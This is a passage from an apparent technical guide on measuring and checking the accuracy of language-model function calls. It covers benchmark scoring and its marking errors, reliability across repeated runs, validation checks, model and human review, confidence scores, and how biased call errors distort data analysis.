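But `count_refunds` doesn't change any records. The database ends up the same whether the model counts paid refunds, counts requested refunds or does nothing. For questions like this, a benchmark also has to check the reply, for example by searching it for the right number.

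A model acting as judge reads the answer or the whole transcript and decides whether it meets a set of criteria. It can accept both "412" and "four hundred and twelve", but it can also approve a fluent description of work that was never done. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong model to judge individual calls but dropped it, partly because it often passed calls with subtly wrong values. Such a judge could easily miss the difference between "requested" and "paid".

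### The Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley leaderboard made AST matching popular, because the method can score calls to thousands of functions without running them. Its current version, the fourth, also includes long conversations, web searches and tests of memory. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives the weights and a sample result for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus:

| Category | Weight | What the model has to do | Qwen-Plus |
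|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Search the web, and store and recall information | 35.8% |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Complete a conversation, sometimes with a function or value missing | 37.5% |
| Live | 10% | Write calls to functions that users contributed | 85.0% |
| Non-live | 10% | Write calls to functions that experts selected | 85.0% |
| Hallucination | 10% | Make no call when no function fits | 95.0% |

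The overall score is

0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85.0 + 85.0 + 95.0) = 52.1%.

With equal weights, the score would be 67.7%. The sample run used only ten questions from each subset, so it is a poor estimate of Qwen-Plus's ability, but its pattern matches the benchmark's main finding. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, report that the best models excel at single calls, but memory, dynamic decisions and long tasks remain difficult.

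The weights are far from proportional to the number of questions in each category. Memory makes up half of the agentic score, so its 465 questions count for 20% of the total, while the 1,351 live calls count for 10%. A model could gain several points overall by improving its web searches without getting any better at filling in the country and two dates for a call like `count_refunds`. For a company that only needs calls like that, the live, non-live and hallucination scores are more useful than the overall score.

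### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench tests whole customer-service conversations. One language model plays the customer, and the model under test has to help while following the company's rules. Its retail part, as *CAST* (2026) describes it, has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change data. The 115 retail tasks include cancellations, returns and exchanges. The airline part has 13 tools and, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), 50 tasks. The task writers worded each request so that the rules allow only one correct outcome, which makes it possible to score a conversation by its final database.

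Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the benchmark in June 2024 and has extended it twice. One extension, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in June 2025 in which the customer can also use tools, for example to change a setting when technical support asks.

The third version, from March 2026, added voice conversations and a banking test. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes the banking test as one in which the model must search 698 company documents for the right policy before acting, and some tools appear only in those documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed only about 25% of the tasks. Giving models the exact documents they needed raised the best result to 40%, so most failures had causes other than the search. A later Sierra post puts the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about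 37%.

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that GPT-5.2 was among the models that scored about 85% on the older τ-bench tasks. A high score on returns and flight changes is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do when it has to find the rules itself.

### Recent scores

The MCP-Atlas benchmark has 1,000 tasks that use 36 real Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. A judge model checks how many of the expected claims appear in the final answer. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* collects results from the laboratories. *E-Bench* (2026) also uses MCP tools but checks the final state and gives no partial credit.

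The table sets these results beside the banking test and AutomationBench, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists under professional work without describing its tasks.

| Benchmark | Published | Model | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench, banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 25% | Sierra |
| MCP-Atlas | by June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | Google |
| MCP-Atlas | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | Anthropic |
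| MCP-Atlas | by June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Anthropic |
| E-Bench | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 73.8% | The benchmark's researchers |
| AutomationBench | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | Not stated; OpenAI published it |
| AutomationBench | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | Not stated; OpenAI published it |

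Google and Anthropic each ran MCP-Atlas with their own software, so the 0.3-point difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 doesn't show which model is better. OpenAI reports its best score across all reasoning-effort settings, so a company that uses a lower setting may get lower scores.

Rankings also change with the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench but was behind it on Microsoft's ThinkingBox. For single calls, a newer or more expensive model may not help. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat wrote 75.6% of calls correctly, compared with 74.6% for the more expensive GPT-5.4. They report that GPT-5.4 sometimes spoiled a call by adding too much text around it.

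### Success on every attempt

Most of these scores are averages over single attempts. A shop whose staff ask the refund question every week also needs to know whether the model will get it right every time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the measure that τ-bench introduced for this:

pass^k = P(all k runs succeed).

Pass^k is the probability that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is only 43% (0.9⁸ = 0.43). Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for the same model is almost 100% over eight attempts. Pass@k suits work in which a person or a test can pick out the good attempt. Pass^k is the relevant figure when each attempt sends money or gives someone a number.

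To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n were all successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, it is 9/45, or 20%.

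That is below the correct value for a model with a 90% success rate, which is 43%, but ten runs of such a model can give other results. It will succeed in all ten about 35% of the time, giving an estimate of 100%. It will succeed in nine about 39% of the time, giving 20%, and in eight about 19% of the time, giving 2%. Any fewer successes give zero. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 43%. Because the estimate for one task varies so much, the average over many tasks is more useful.

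The 43% also assumes that every task has the same 90% success rate. Real tasks differ in difficulty, as the results for Kimi K3 on *E-Bench* show:

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | If every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| At least one success in three | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| Three successes in three | 58.8% | 40.2% |

Kimi K3 solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. It is therefore more dependable on the tasks it can do than its average suggests, but retrying a failed task is less likely to help. A model that averages 90% over a mixed set of tasks could have a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) from 43% to 90%.

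Models that perform similarly on their best attempts can differ greatly in consistency. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that on the APIFlow-Bench benchmark, models' rates of success in at least one of five runs differed by at most 7 percentage points, but their rates of success in all five differed by as much as 44.

### Is reliability improving as fast as accuracy?

Researchers at Princeton University, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), measured reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, counting GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings as two:

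| Vendor | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (two settings), o1, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3 |

Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing and handling files. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the requests, changed the format of the tools and made some calls fail.

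They measured the consistency of outcomes as

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Because steady failure counts as perfect consistency, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random choice between tokens, to zero for the OpenAI and Google models without a reasoning mode and for their Anthropic equivalents. These models were still inconsistent, so a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a model will answer the refund question the same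 way twice.

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

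Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which answers to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop find the wrong 20%.

The overall reliability score combines consistency, the quality of the confidence estimates and robustness to changes. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failed calls and altered formats well but varied widely in how they handled reworded requests. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds.

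The finding that accuracy alone doesn't produce consistency is well supported, but the size of the gap depends on how the score is defined. A model loses points for reaching the same right answer by different routes or at different cost. Those differences matter in an audit, but not to someone who only wants the number of refunds. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, and each benchmark used a single program to connect the model to its tools. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

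### How often do the benchmarks mark correctly?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., July 2026) compared the verdicts of four benchmarks with those of human experts. Three experts reviewed each model's calls, the results, the changes to the data and the final reply, and settled their differences by discussion. This took 89 hours, or almost 11 minutes per task. They disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

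| Benchmark | Scoring method | Model | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final state and checks of the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | AST matching and final state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

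According to the paper, τ²-bench wrongly failed eight tasks and wrongly passed three. Correcting these errors would raise Kimi K2.6's score by about 4.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't separate wrongful failures from wrongful passes in the other 81 disagreements, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks understate or overstate models' performance overall.

In one wrongly failed task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The model correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708, but the benchmark searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one wrongly passed task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the model transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The task passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

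Many of the Berkeley failures came from comparing too much of the final state. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were state mismatches. Some of these were real mistakes, but others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The model's behaviour varied between runs, and so did the marking, because the judge model wrote new criteria for each task every time. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the spread in scores.

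With this much variation, if two equally good models each ran the benchmark once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2), so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging 23 runs reduces the uncertainty in one model's score to about 1.1 points.

The 18.5% is less certain than the spread between runs. The paper gives no rule for selecting the tasks, although 200 is a small part of the Berkeley leaderboard's 5,106 questions. According to one passage, the experts inspected "each flagged instance". If the team flagged tasks that already looked suspicious, the rate would be too high. The team also tested only one model on each benchmark, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper appears to have been written in haste, since the flight example is under the retail benchmark and some references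 have placeholders instead of numbers.

The researchers also have an interest in the result, because two of the four work at the company CoreThink AI and the paper presents their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a better design. Tool-Veritas checks the final state first and uses a judge model only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and the other 19 were all runs it wrongly failed. But it used different tasks and mostly different models, so the researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison. For a fair comparison, an independent team would need to apply both kinds of scoring to the same runs.

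### Errors in the reference calls

Other groups have found faults in the same kinds of benchmark, which makes the audit's general conclusion more credible. An earlier review found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy significantly and improved calibration. A model that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three older parts, using fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others.

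Agarwal and colleagues also corrected CONFETTI, a set of conversations from Amazon's cloud division, changing 27% of its 506 entries before using it. GPT-5 flagged suspected errors and proposed new reference calls, and a human reviewer accepted, edited or declined each proposal. This is much faster than checking every entry by hand, but it can miss mistakes that GPT-5 would also make. It may also favour models that interpret requests as GPT-5 does, and six of the eight models in the study came from OpenAI.

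A benchmark can also give a model the answers by accident. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, HAL removed one set of τ-bench results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the prompt included tasks from the test. For the same reason, a shop that writes its own test should keep its refund questions out of the prompt and the tool's example inputs. It should also have a second person check the reference calls before counting a mismatch as the model's error.

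## Checking a call before it runs

A benchmark score estimates how often a model's calls are wrong, but it doesn't identify which of a shop's own calls are wrong. The application receives every call before running it, so it can check each one for errors. Some checks take almost no time, while others need a model or a person to review the call, so the application should run the quick ones first.

### Six checks, from cheap to costly

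| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The status "refunded" | "GE" instead of "DE" |
| Rules across fields | A start date after the end date, or a country where the shop doesn't sell | A real quarter, but the wrong one |
| Dry run or query plan | A query that names a missing column | A query that leaves out the last afternoon of the quarter |
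| Read-back to the user | August to October, when the user meant July to September | A time-zone problem that the user doesn't know about |
| Second model's review | "requested" for refunds the shop gave | A misreading that both models share |
| Human approval | A refund to the wrong Ms Weber | Anything the approver doesn't read |

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) argues for the same order in another field, the mapping of arguments in text. Its model reviewer found nearly all structural defects, but it had three problems that a few lines of code comparing two dates would avoid: it flagged about 10% of the correct graphs, could give a different verdict on the same graph, and cost far more than a fixed program.

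Strict mode already does most of the work in the first row. For the second, the shop's developers could write:

```python
from datetime import date

def find_problem(call, today, countries):
    if call["country"] not in countries:
        return "Unknown country. Use one of: " + ", ".join(countries)
    try:
        start = date.fromisoformat(call["start_date"])
        end = date.fromisoformat(call["end_date"])
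    except ValueError:
        return "Both dates must be real calendar days"
    if start > end:
        return "start_date is after end_date"
    if start > today:
        return "start_date is in the future"
    return None
```

The application sends any message back to the model, which can then correct the call.

Rules like these can catch many errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a fixed program on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks on syntax and on whether the program existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from comparing a command's options with help texts that didn't list every option. A country list would cause similar false alarms if nobody had updated it since the shop began selling in Spain.

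Althoubi also compared ways of telling software which part of a file to edit. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that gave a line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced mostly failed with an error instead. The shop could add a similar check to `issue_refund` by requiring the customer's name as well as the order ID. If the model copied the wrong ID, the name and ID wouldn't match and the application could stop the call.

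A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. For `issue_refund`, it could return the order, the customer and the amount. For SQL, most databases can produce a query plan, which lists the tables a query would read and estimates the number of rows. Planning fails if a column doesn't exist. An expert could also notice from the plan that a query about customers' home countries never reads the `addresses` table, but the plan won't reveal a wrong date boundary. Running `count_refunds` changes nothing, so a dry run of it would add little.

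### Reading the call back

A read-back restates the call in plain language and waits for the user to confirm it: "Count refunds paid to customers living in Germany from 1 July to 30 September 2026?" Ordinary code should build this sentence from the call's arguments. If the model writes it, the sentence may repeat the user's request even when the call contains different dates.

The evidence on read-backs comes mainly from small studies of generated SQL. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let users correct a query by editing a plain-language explanation of each step. This worked better than several leading systems of the time in tests on several datasets and a study with 24 people. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested representative methods of finding and repairing wrong queries with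 26 people, and found that the methods had limitations in handling the errors newer models made in complex tasks. *SQLucid* (2024) cites earlier work in which students got lost in long queries, and concludes that explanations should be short and well organised.

A call with four arguments is much easier to read back than a long query, so users would probably catch more errors in it. But these studies don't measure how often people notice a wrong date in a function call. A read-back also interrupts the user, so the application should use one only for calls that are expensive or change data.

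### Does a second model help?

In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a second model reviewed GPT-4o's calls before they ran. If the reviewer found a mistake, GPT-4o received its comments and tried again. The reviewer was GPT-5 mini for the Berkeley leaderboard and GPT-4o for τ²-bench. The table gives the share of correct results.

| Test | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
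| Berkeley, expert-selected functions: a tool fits | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Berkeley, expert-selected functions: no tool fits | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Berkeley, user-contributed functions: a tool fits | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Berkeley, user-contributed functions: no tool fits | 77.6% | 83.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% |

On the Berkeley tests, review helped most when the right response was to make no call, and it did little for ordinary calls. The average gain of 7.1 points on τ²-bench came entirely from telecom. In one configuration, review raised the average time per Berkeley request from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds. Early reviewers rejected valid calls as incomplete for lacking a result, although a call can't have a result before it runs. An explicit instruction reduced these needless rounds of review from 23% of cases to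 8%.

Reviewing only certain calls would save time. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones to review by randomly assigning each proposed call to run directly or go to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. Randomising individual calls within a task allowed a separate estimate of the effect of review for each tool. On τ-bench's retail tasks, reviewing order cancellations and item changes helped GPT-5 nano, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was uncertain. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, though it helped for lookups of account details.

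On ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the final score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). Across all time and calculation tools, the estimated gain was only 1.8 points and could have been zero. Dates are a plausible target for review in the refund example too. But the analysis covered 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, about two of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Both agents were also small models, and a reviewer may find fewer errors to correct in a stronger model's calls.

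Model reviewers are more likely to reject a correct value if nobody stated it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of single arguments, with each judge's threshold set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. Judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though they could see the default in the schema. The gap was 56 to 81 points when the value came from an earlier result that the judge could no longer see.

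The same mistake could happen with the date "2026-07-01". The user said only "last quarter", so a reviewer has to work out the date before approving it. Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by giving a separate model the full history but not the proposed value. That model wrote down the value it expected and its source, and the judge used this as a reference. Every judge they tested became better at telling right values from wrong ones.

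But the reference has to be right. When the researchers instead showed judges snippets of history that contained a wrong value, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong arguments. If the model that derives the dates and the model that wrote the call make the same mistake about the shop's financial year, the reviewer will probably approve the wrong quarter.

### Human approval

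Calls that the shop can't undo, such as a bank transfer, should need a person's approval, but people who are prompted often start clicking "approve" without paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of that coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

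A test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to the software blog Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used its safety data to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. Shell commands are also harder to read than a refund. Still, the decline within a session is a good reason to ask people for approval rarely.

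Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. If a model proposes 30 refunds, users may therefore check one list with names, amounts and a total more carefully than 30 separate prompts.

### Scores for a model's confidence

The application could also reserve the costly checks for calls the model seems unsure about. Three scores measure this in different ways.

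The summed negative log-likelihood uses the probability the model gave each token as it wrote the call. For a call with tokens y₁ to y_L,

U = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_L)],

where each probability takes the request and the earlier tokens into account. A higher U means less confidence. Suppose the model is almost certain of every token in the refund call except the start month, "07", with probability 0.9, and "paid", with 0.6. Then U = −log(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.62, using natural logarithms.

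To measure agreement, the application sends the same request several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the resulting calls by meaning. Agreement is the share of calls in the largest group. If seven of ten calls count paid refunds and three count requested ones, agreement is 0.7.

Semantic entropy considers all the groups:

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q_K log q_K),

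where q₁ is the weight of the first group, and so on. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave its calls, and the discrete version simply uses the group's share of the samples. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, H is 0.61. If all ten calls agree, it is 0.

The result depends on how the application groups the calls. Suppose three of the seven "paid" calls list the arguments in a different order. Grouping by text would produce groups of four, three and three, and H would rise to 1.09, although the model is no less certain about what to count. Grouping by AST, the parsed structure of the call, keeps the seven together.

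### How well do the scores find wrong calls?

Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. With 80 wrong and 920 correct calls, an AUROC of 0.76 means that the wrong call has the higher score in 76% of the 73,600 possible pairs, again counting ties as half.

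*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The combined test set had 1,000 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, some of which needed several calls or a choice between functions. The researchers left out the 3.4% of outputs that didn't parse, since those couldn't run.

| Score | Extra samples | Needs token probabilities | Mean AUROC |
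|---|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log-likelihood | 0 | Yes | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by exact text | 10 | Yes | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by AST | 10 | Yes | 0.74 |
| Discrete semantic entropy, grouped by AST | 10 | No | 0.74 |
| Agreement, grouped by AST | 10 | No | 0.74 |
| Length of the call | 0 | No | 0.61 |

AST grouping slightly improved semantic entropy on eight of the study's ten task sets and combinations. The likelihood score's lead over AST-grouped semantic entropy wasn't statistically significant on the combined set, but it was when the test also included calls to functions that didn't fit the request. The likelihood score is the better choice where it is available, mainly because it needs no extra samples.

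Sampling helps less with function calls than with ordinary questions because models write calls with little variation. The average token probability was 0.97 for calls, compared with 0.71 for answers to a set of general-knowledge questions. In one case, a model added an argument, `year=1882`, that didn't belong in the call. All its samples had the same meaning, so entropy didn't reveal the error. In the refund example, a model that always interprets "last quarter" as the calendar quarter would also produce consistent samples, even if the shop means the financial quarter.

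The scores were still useful for choosing which requests to decline. When the models declined the 30% with the least certain calls, accuracy on the rest rose from just under 92% to 96% for the simplest tasks and from 79% to 86% for the hardest. These results used a version of the likelihood score that counts tokens that can affect the meaning, such as "paid", and leaves out most of those that the syntax dictates, such as an equals sign.

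### When the API hides the probabilities

Many of the strongest commercial models don't disclose token probabilities, which is one reason Ye and colleagues didn't test them. Agreement and discrete semantic entropy can still be used with such models because they need only the finished calls, and they did about as well as ordinary semantic entropy in the study. But taking ten extra samples means paying for ten more replies, and the study doesn't show whether these scores work equally well for much larger models.

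Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation but is less dependable. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

Even visible probabilities can mislead when strict mode is on. In the earlier example of constrained decoding, the model gave "requested" a probability of 0.2, and blocking "approved" raised it to 0.67. A score based on the second number wouldn't show that the model gave a higher probability to a value the schema doesn't allow. Developers who run their own models can avoid this by using the probabilities from before the constraint.

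They can also look inside the model. Yu and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state just before it writes an argument's value. The probe estimates the probability that the value will be correct as

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, a long list of numbers, and w and b are weights learned from values already marked right or wrong. On the kind of data it was trained on, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for token log-probability. Because it scores each argument separately, it could direct a reviewer to `status` instead of the whole call.

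The probe kept almost all its accuracy on the next training checkpoint of the same model. On a different dataset, NESTFUL, its AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. A company would therefore need labeled examples from its own tools, as well as access to the model's internals. It doesn't have that access with GPT or Claude.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a call is correct, L the loss if a wrong call runs, and C the cost of reviewing it. If a review always catches the error, it is worthwhile when

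(1 − p) × L > C, or equivalently p < 1 − C/L.

If a mistake in a refund would cost $200 and a review costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 5/200 = 0.975, so the shop should review the call if it is less than 97.5% likely to be correct. If a wrong count would cost only $4 to fix, a $5 review is never worthwhile.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share r of them, the condition becomes r × (1 − p) × L > C. At the 13.6% catch rate from the test with dangerous commands, the threshold falls from 0.975 to about 0.82. A careless review of a fairly safe call is therefore not worthwhile. Reviewers who reject correct calls lower the threshold further.

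Suppose the model writes 1,000 such calls, of which 80 are wrong. The shop reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence and catches 50 errors. Reviewing 200 calls at random would catch only about 16. The other 800 calls run unreviewed with 30 errors among them, an error rate of 3.75% instead of 8%. The reviews cost $1,000 and prevent $10,000 in losses.

The shop should probably review more than 200 calls. The average expected loss on an unreviewed call is 3.75% × $200 = $7.50, and a review costs $5. The shop should continue down the list until the next call's chance of being wrong falls below 2.5% ($5 ÷ $200).

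To find that point, the shop needs p to be well calibrated. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all 1,000 calls had scores of at least 0.98, the rule would send none of them to review. The shop would expect to lose at most $4 per call but would actually lose $16. If p is too low, the shop pays for needless reviews. For example, a call that is 99% likely to be correct has an expected loss of $2, but a score of 0.9 would trigger a $5 review.

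Ye and colleagues found that probabilities computed from the summed likelihood were mostly too low, while those computed from the average over tokens were much too high. Counting only the tokens that affect the meaning made the summed score better calibrated.

A shop can also correct the scores itself by fitting a curve to calls that people have already checked, for example

p = 1 / (1 + e^(aU + b)),

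where a and b are the values that best match the share of correct calls at each level of U. As long as a is positive, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the calls, so AUROC stays the same. The shop has to refit the curve when it changes the model or its tools. It should also check different kinds of request separately, because a curve that is right on average can be too confident about questions with relative dates and too cautious about the rest.

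Chains of calls need their own check. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. In their experiments, an overall average hid overconfidence in the later steps. Until the shop has enough checked calls to fit a curve, it can review a fixed number of the least certain calls each day, which only requires ranking calls reasonably well by certainty.

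## Checking results before they enter an analysis

A wrong call misleads one person when an application is answering a single question, but when an analyst runs 10,000 calls and puts the results in a table, the errors become part of the data. Random errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, but a model's errors often don't, because the model tends to misread similar requests in the same way.

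*Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that a coding agent that misread a task wrote nearly the same wrong fix on every run. Of the tasks that GPT-5 or Llama 4 reliably failed without any warning sign, both models failed about half. Repeating a request or taking a vote between models would therefore leave many such errors in place. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because it reduces random error but leaves the average wrong.

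### How unequal errors create a difference

Suppose the shop has started selling in the United States and wants to know whether American customers wait longer for refunds than German ones. It has 5,000 messages from each country in which customers say when they sent their goods back. For each message, the model calls a function with the order number and that date, and the function returns whether the refund took more than 14 days. The true rate of late refunds is 10% in both countries.

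American customers write 6 July as 7/6/2026, which the model sometimes reads as 7 June. It gets 20% of the American dates wrong but only 2% of the German ones. A wrong date can be earlier or later than the real one, so we assume that half of the refunds with wrong dates are classified as late, whether or not they were.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| True share of late refunds | 10% | 10% |
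| Wrong dates | 2% | 20% |
| Late, from correct dates | 0.98 × 10% = 9.8% | 0.80 × 10% = 8.0% |
| "Late", from wrong dates | 0.02 × 50% = 1.0% | 0.20 × 50% = 10.0% |
| Measured share | 10.8% | 18.0% |

The shop measures a gap of 7.2 percentage points where none exists. The gap is about ten times its standard error, so it would pass any significance test. The same errors can hide a real difference. If 17.3% of German refunds and 10% of American refunds were late, the shop would measure about 18% in both countries.

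Error rates differ between groups of users. For *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues translated the Berkeley leaderboard and tested five open-weight models. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on average when users wrote in Arabic, whether the tool descriptions were in Arabic or English. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes an error that depends on the user's language, in which the model picks the right function and argument names but writes a value in the wrong language. A French customer's search for "chaussures" might become a search for "shoes", which would find little in a French catalogue.

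### Silent errors in data analysis

Analysts increasingly let a model write and run the whole analysis, and the results can be wrong without any error message, like the faulty SQL queries that run normally. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. For each question, the model wrote a program to find the answer three times under each of four conditions.

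| What the model received | Exactly right | Wrong, among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also up to two retries, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Also up to two retries, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description cut the number of runs with wrong filters from 39 in 90 to 4. A second attempt with error messages was not measurably better than one without them, probably because the messages reported only why a program had failed to run. The remaining error rate was about one in five. With error messages, 15 of the 21 wrong answers had the wrong shape or unit, and an analyst would often notice a list where a single number belonged. The other six had wrong filters or values.

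*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which the data-analysis agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a wrong result that looked normal. In one case, it tried to put two top-five rankings side by side but paired each entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a tidy 25-row table.

Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each operation against what the agent has already seen of the data. For example, if a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States". On the same 1,054 tasks, the system reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. Most of the improvement came from fewer faulty transformations and outputs. The share of delivered answers that used the wrong data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, since software can't easily tell which data the user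 meant.

### How to audit the calls

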